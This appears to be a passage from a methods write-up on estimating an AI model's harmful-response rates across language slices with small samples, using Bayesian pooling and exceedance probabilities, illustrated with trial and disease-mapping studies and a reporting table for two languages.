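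Disease mapping provides evidence that exceedance probabilities detect dangers that pooled estimates understate. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, simulated disease counts in 532 English wards, a few of which had raised risks. When the true risk was three times normal, pooling typically reduced the estimate to about half the true value, but flagging wards with at least a 70% to 80% probability of above-normal risk detected these wards almost every time. Smaller excesses were often missed unless a ward had many expected cases. Most harm slices have fewer expected events than those wards, so evaluators are likely to miss moderate dangers too.

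Some evaluations instead report how groups rank against each other. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates each US job-training centre's probability of being in the lower, middle or upper tier, to inform decisions such as contract renewal. For harm, a fixed threshold is usually better, because some language will always be in the worst tier even if every language is safe.

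### Does pooling hide harm to small groups?

Pooling J's data with the other languages lowers its estimated harm rate from 15% to about 10%, or to 5% with a strong prior. Speakers of J could reasonably object that results from other languages have made a real danger to them look smaller. The objection is most serious for small groups, because pooling changes their estimates most.

Pooling can reverse the direction of a subgroup estimate. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial in 1,202 lymphoma patients, in which the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by about a third. Among low-risk patients, the unpooled estimate was a 17% increase in that rate, with an interval from a 37% reduction to a 119% increase. All six pooled estimates for these patients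 were reductions, of between 11% and 32%, but the trial data can't establish which estimate is right.

Their simulations can test the objection because the true effects were known. In one scenario, the treatment helped every subgroup except one, which got no benefit. Pooling biased that subgroup's estimate towards a benefit, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 73% to 93% of trials, compared with 95% without pooling. The objection is therefore correct about that subgroup's own estimate.

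Pooling was nevertheless better at finding the subgroup, ranking it worst in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for unpooled estimates. An evaluator doesn't know beforehand which subgroup is dangerous and will look at whichever one appears worst. For that subgroup, the unpooled intervals contained the true rate 81% of the time, and the pooled intervals 89% to 93%.

When samples are small, flagging languages by their raw harm rates misses some with high true rates and flags some with low ones. Suppose evaluators grade 20 responses per language and flag every language with a raw rate of at least 10%. They would miss a language with a true rate of 12% in 29% of samples and flag one with a true rate of 2.4% in 8% of samples. If they instead flagged every language with at least one harmful response, they would miss the first language in 8% of samples and flag the second in 38%.

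The cost ratio can also offset the caution that pooling adds. With the beta prior at a strength of 14 and a cut-off of 0.2, the exceedance rule flags any language with at least two harmful responses in 20, as a raw cut-off of 10% would. At a strength of 100, it would not flag language J even with three harmful responses. Pooling hides harm when the prior assumes the languages are too similar, or when someone compares the pooled average with the threshold and ignores the uncertainty. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates shows affected users what the model has changed.

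### What to report for each slice

The next table shows a possible reporting form, filled in for J and H. Its main model is the beta-binomial with a prior mean of 3% and a strength of 14, and its ranges cover the five models in the table of flags.

| Item | Language J | Language H |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful / graded | 3/20 | 0/25 |
| Direct estimate (95% Wilson interval) | 15.0% (5.2% to 36.0%) | 0.0% (0% to 13.3%) |
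| Pooled estimate (95% interval) | 10.1% (2.5% to 22%) | 1.1% (0% to 4.4%) |
| Weight on the slice's own data | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Pooled estimate under other models | 5.0% to 11.9% | 1.1% to 2.4% |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 10% | 0.44 | below 0.01 |
| Same probability under other models | 0.02 to 0.90 | about 0.01 or less |
| Decision | Grade more responses | No flag at the 10% threshold |

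The ranges matter more than the intervals for J, because each interval assumes its own model is right. A full report would also state how the evaluators sampled the responses, who or what graded them, and the threshold and cost ratio, which they should set before seeing the results. It can include the informativeness of the whole set of slices, but Lee cautions that high informativeness does not make any slice's rank certain.

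### When to grade more responses instead

More grading is the best choice when reasonable models lead to different decisions and a likely mistake would be worse than the expense of the extra responses. H does not need more data for a threshold of 10%, since every model leads to the same decision. If the threshold were 2%, the models' estimates for H would fall on both sides of it.

Grading another 80 randomly chosen responses could settle whether to flag J. Suppose missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so evaluators flag J if the probability that its harm rate exceeds 10% is above 0.1. If two of the new responses are harmful, J's total is 5 in 100, and that probability is below 0.04 under all five models. If ten are harmful, the total is 13 in 100, and even the prior with a strength of 100 gives a probability of about 0.15, so evaluators would flag J under every model. With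 a number in between, the models might still lead to different decisions, but J's rate would then probably be close enough to 10% that either mistake would be less serious.

The evaluators should also report the rate in the 80 new responses separately. They singled J out because its first 20 responses looked bad, so the rate in that sample probably overstates the danger. They didn't use the new responses to select J, so the direct estimate from those responses doesn't have this bias.
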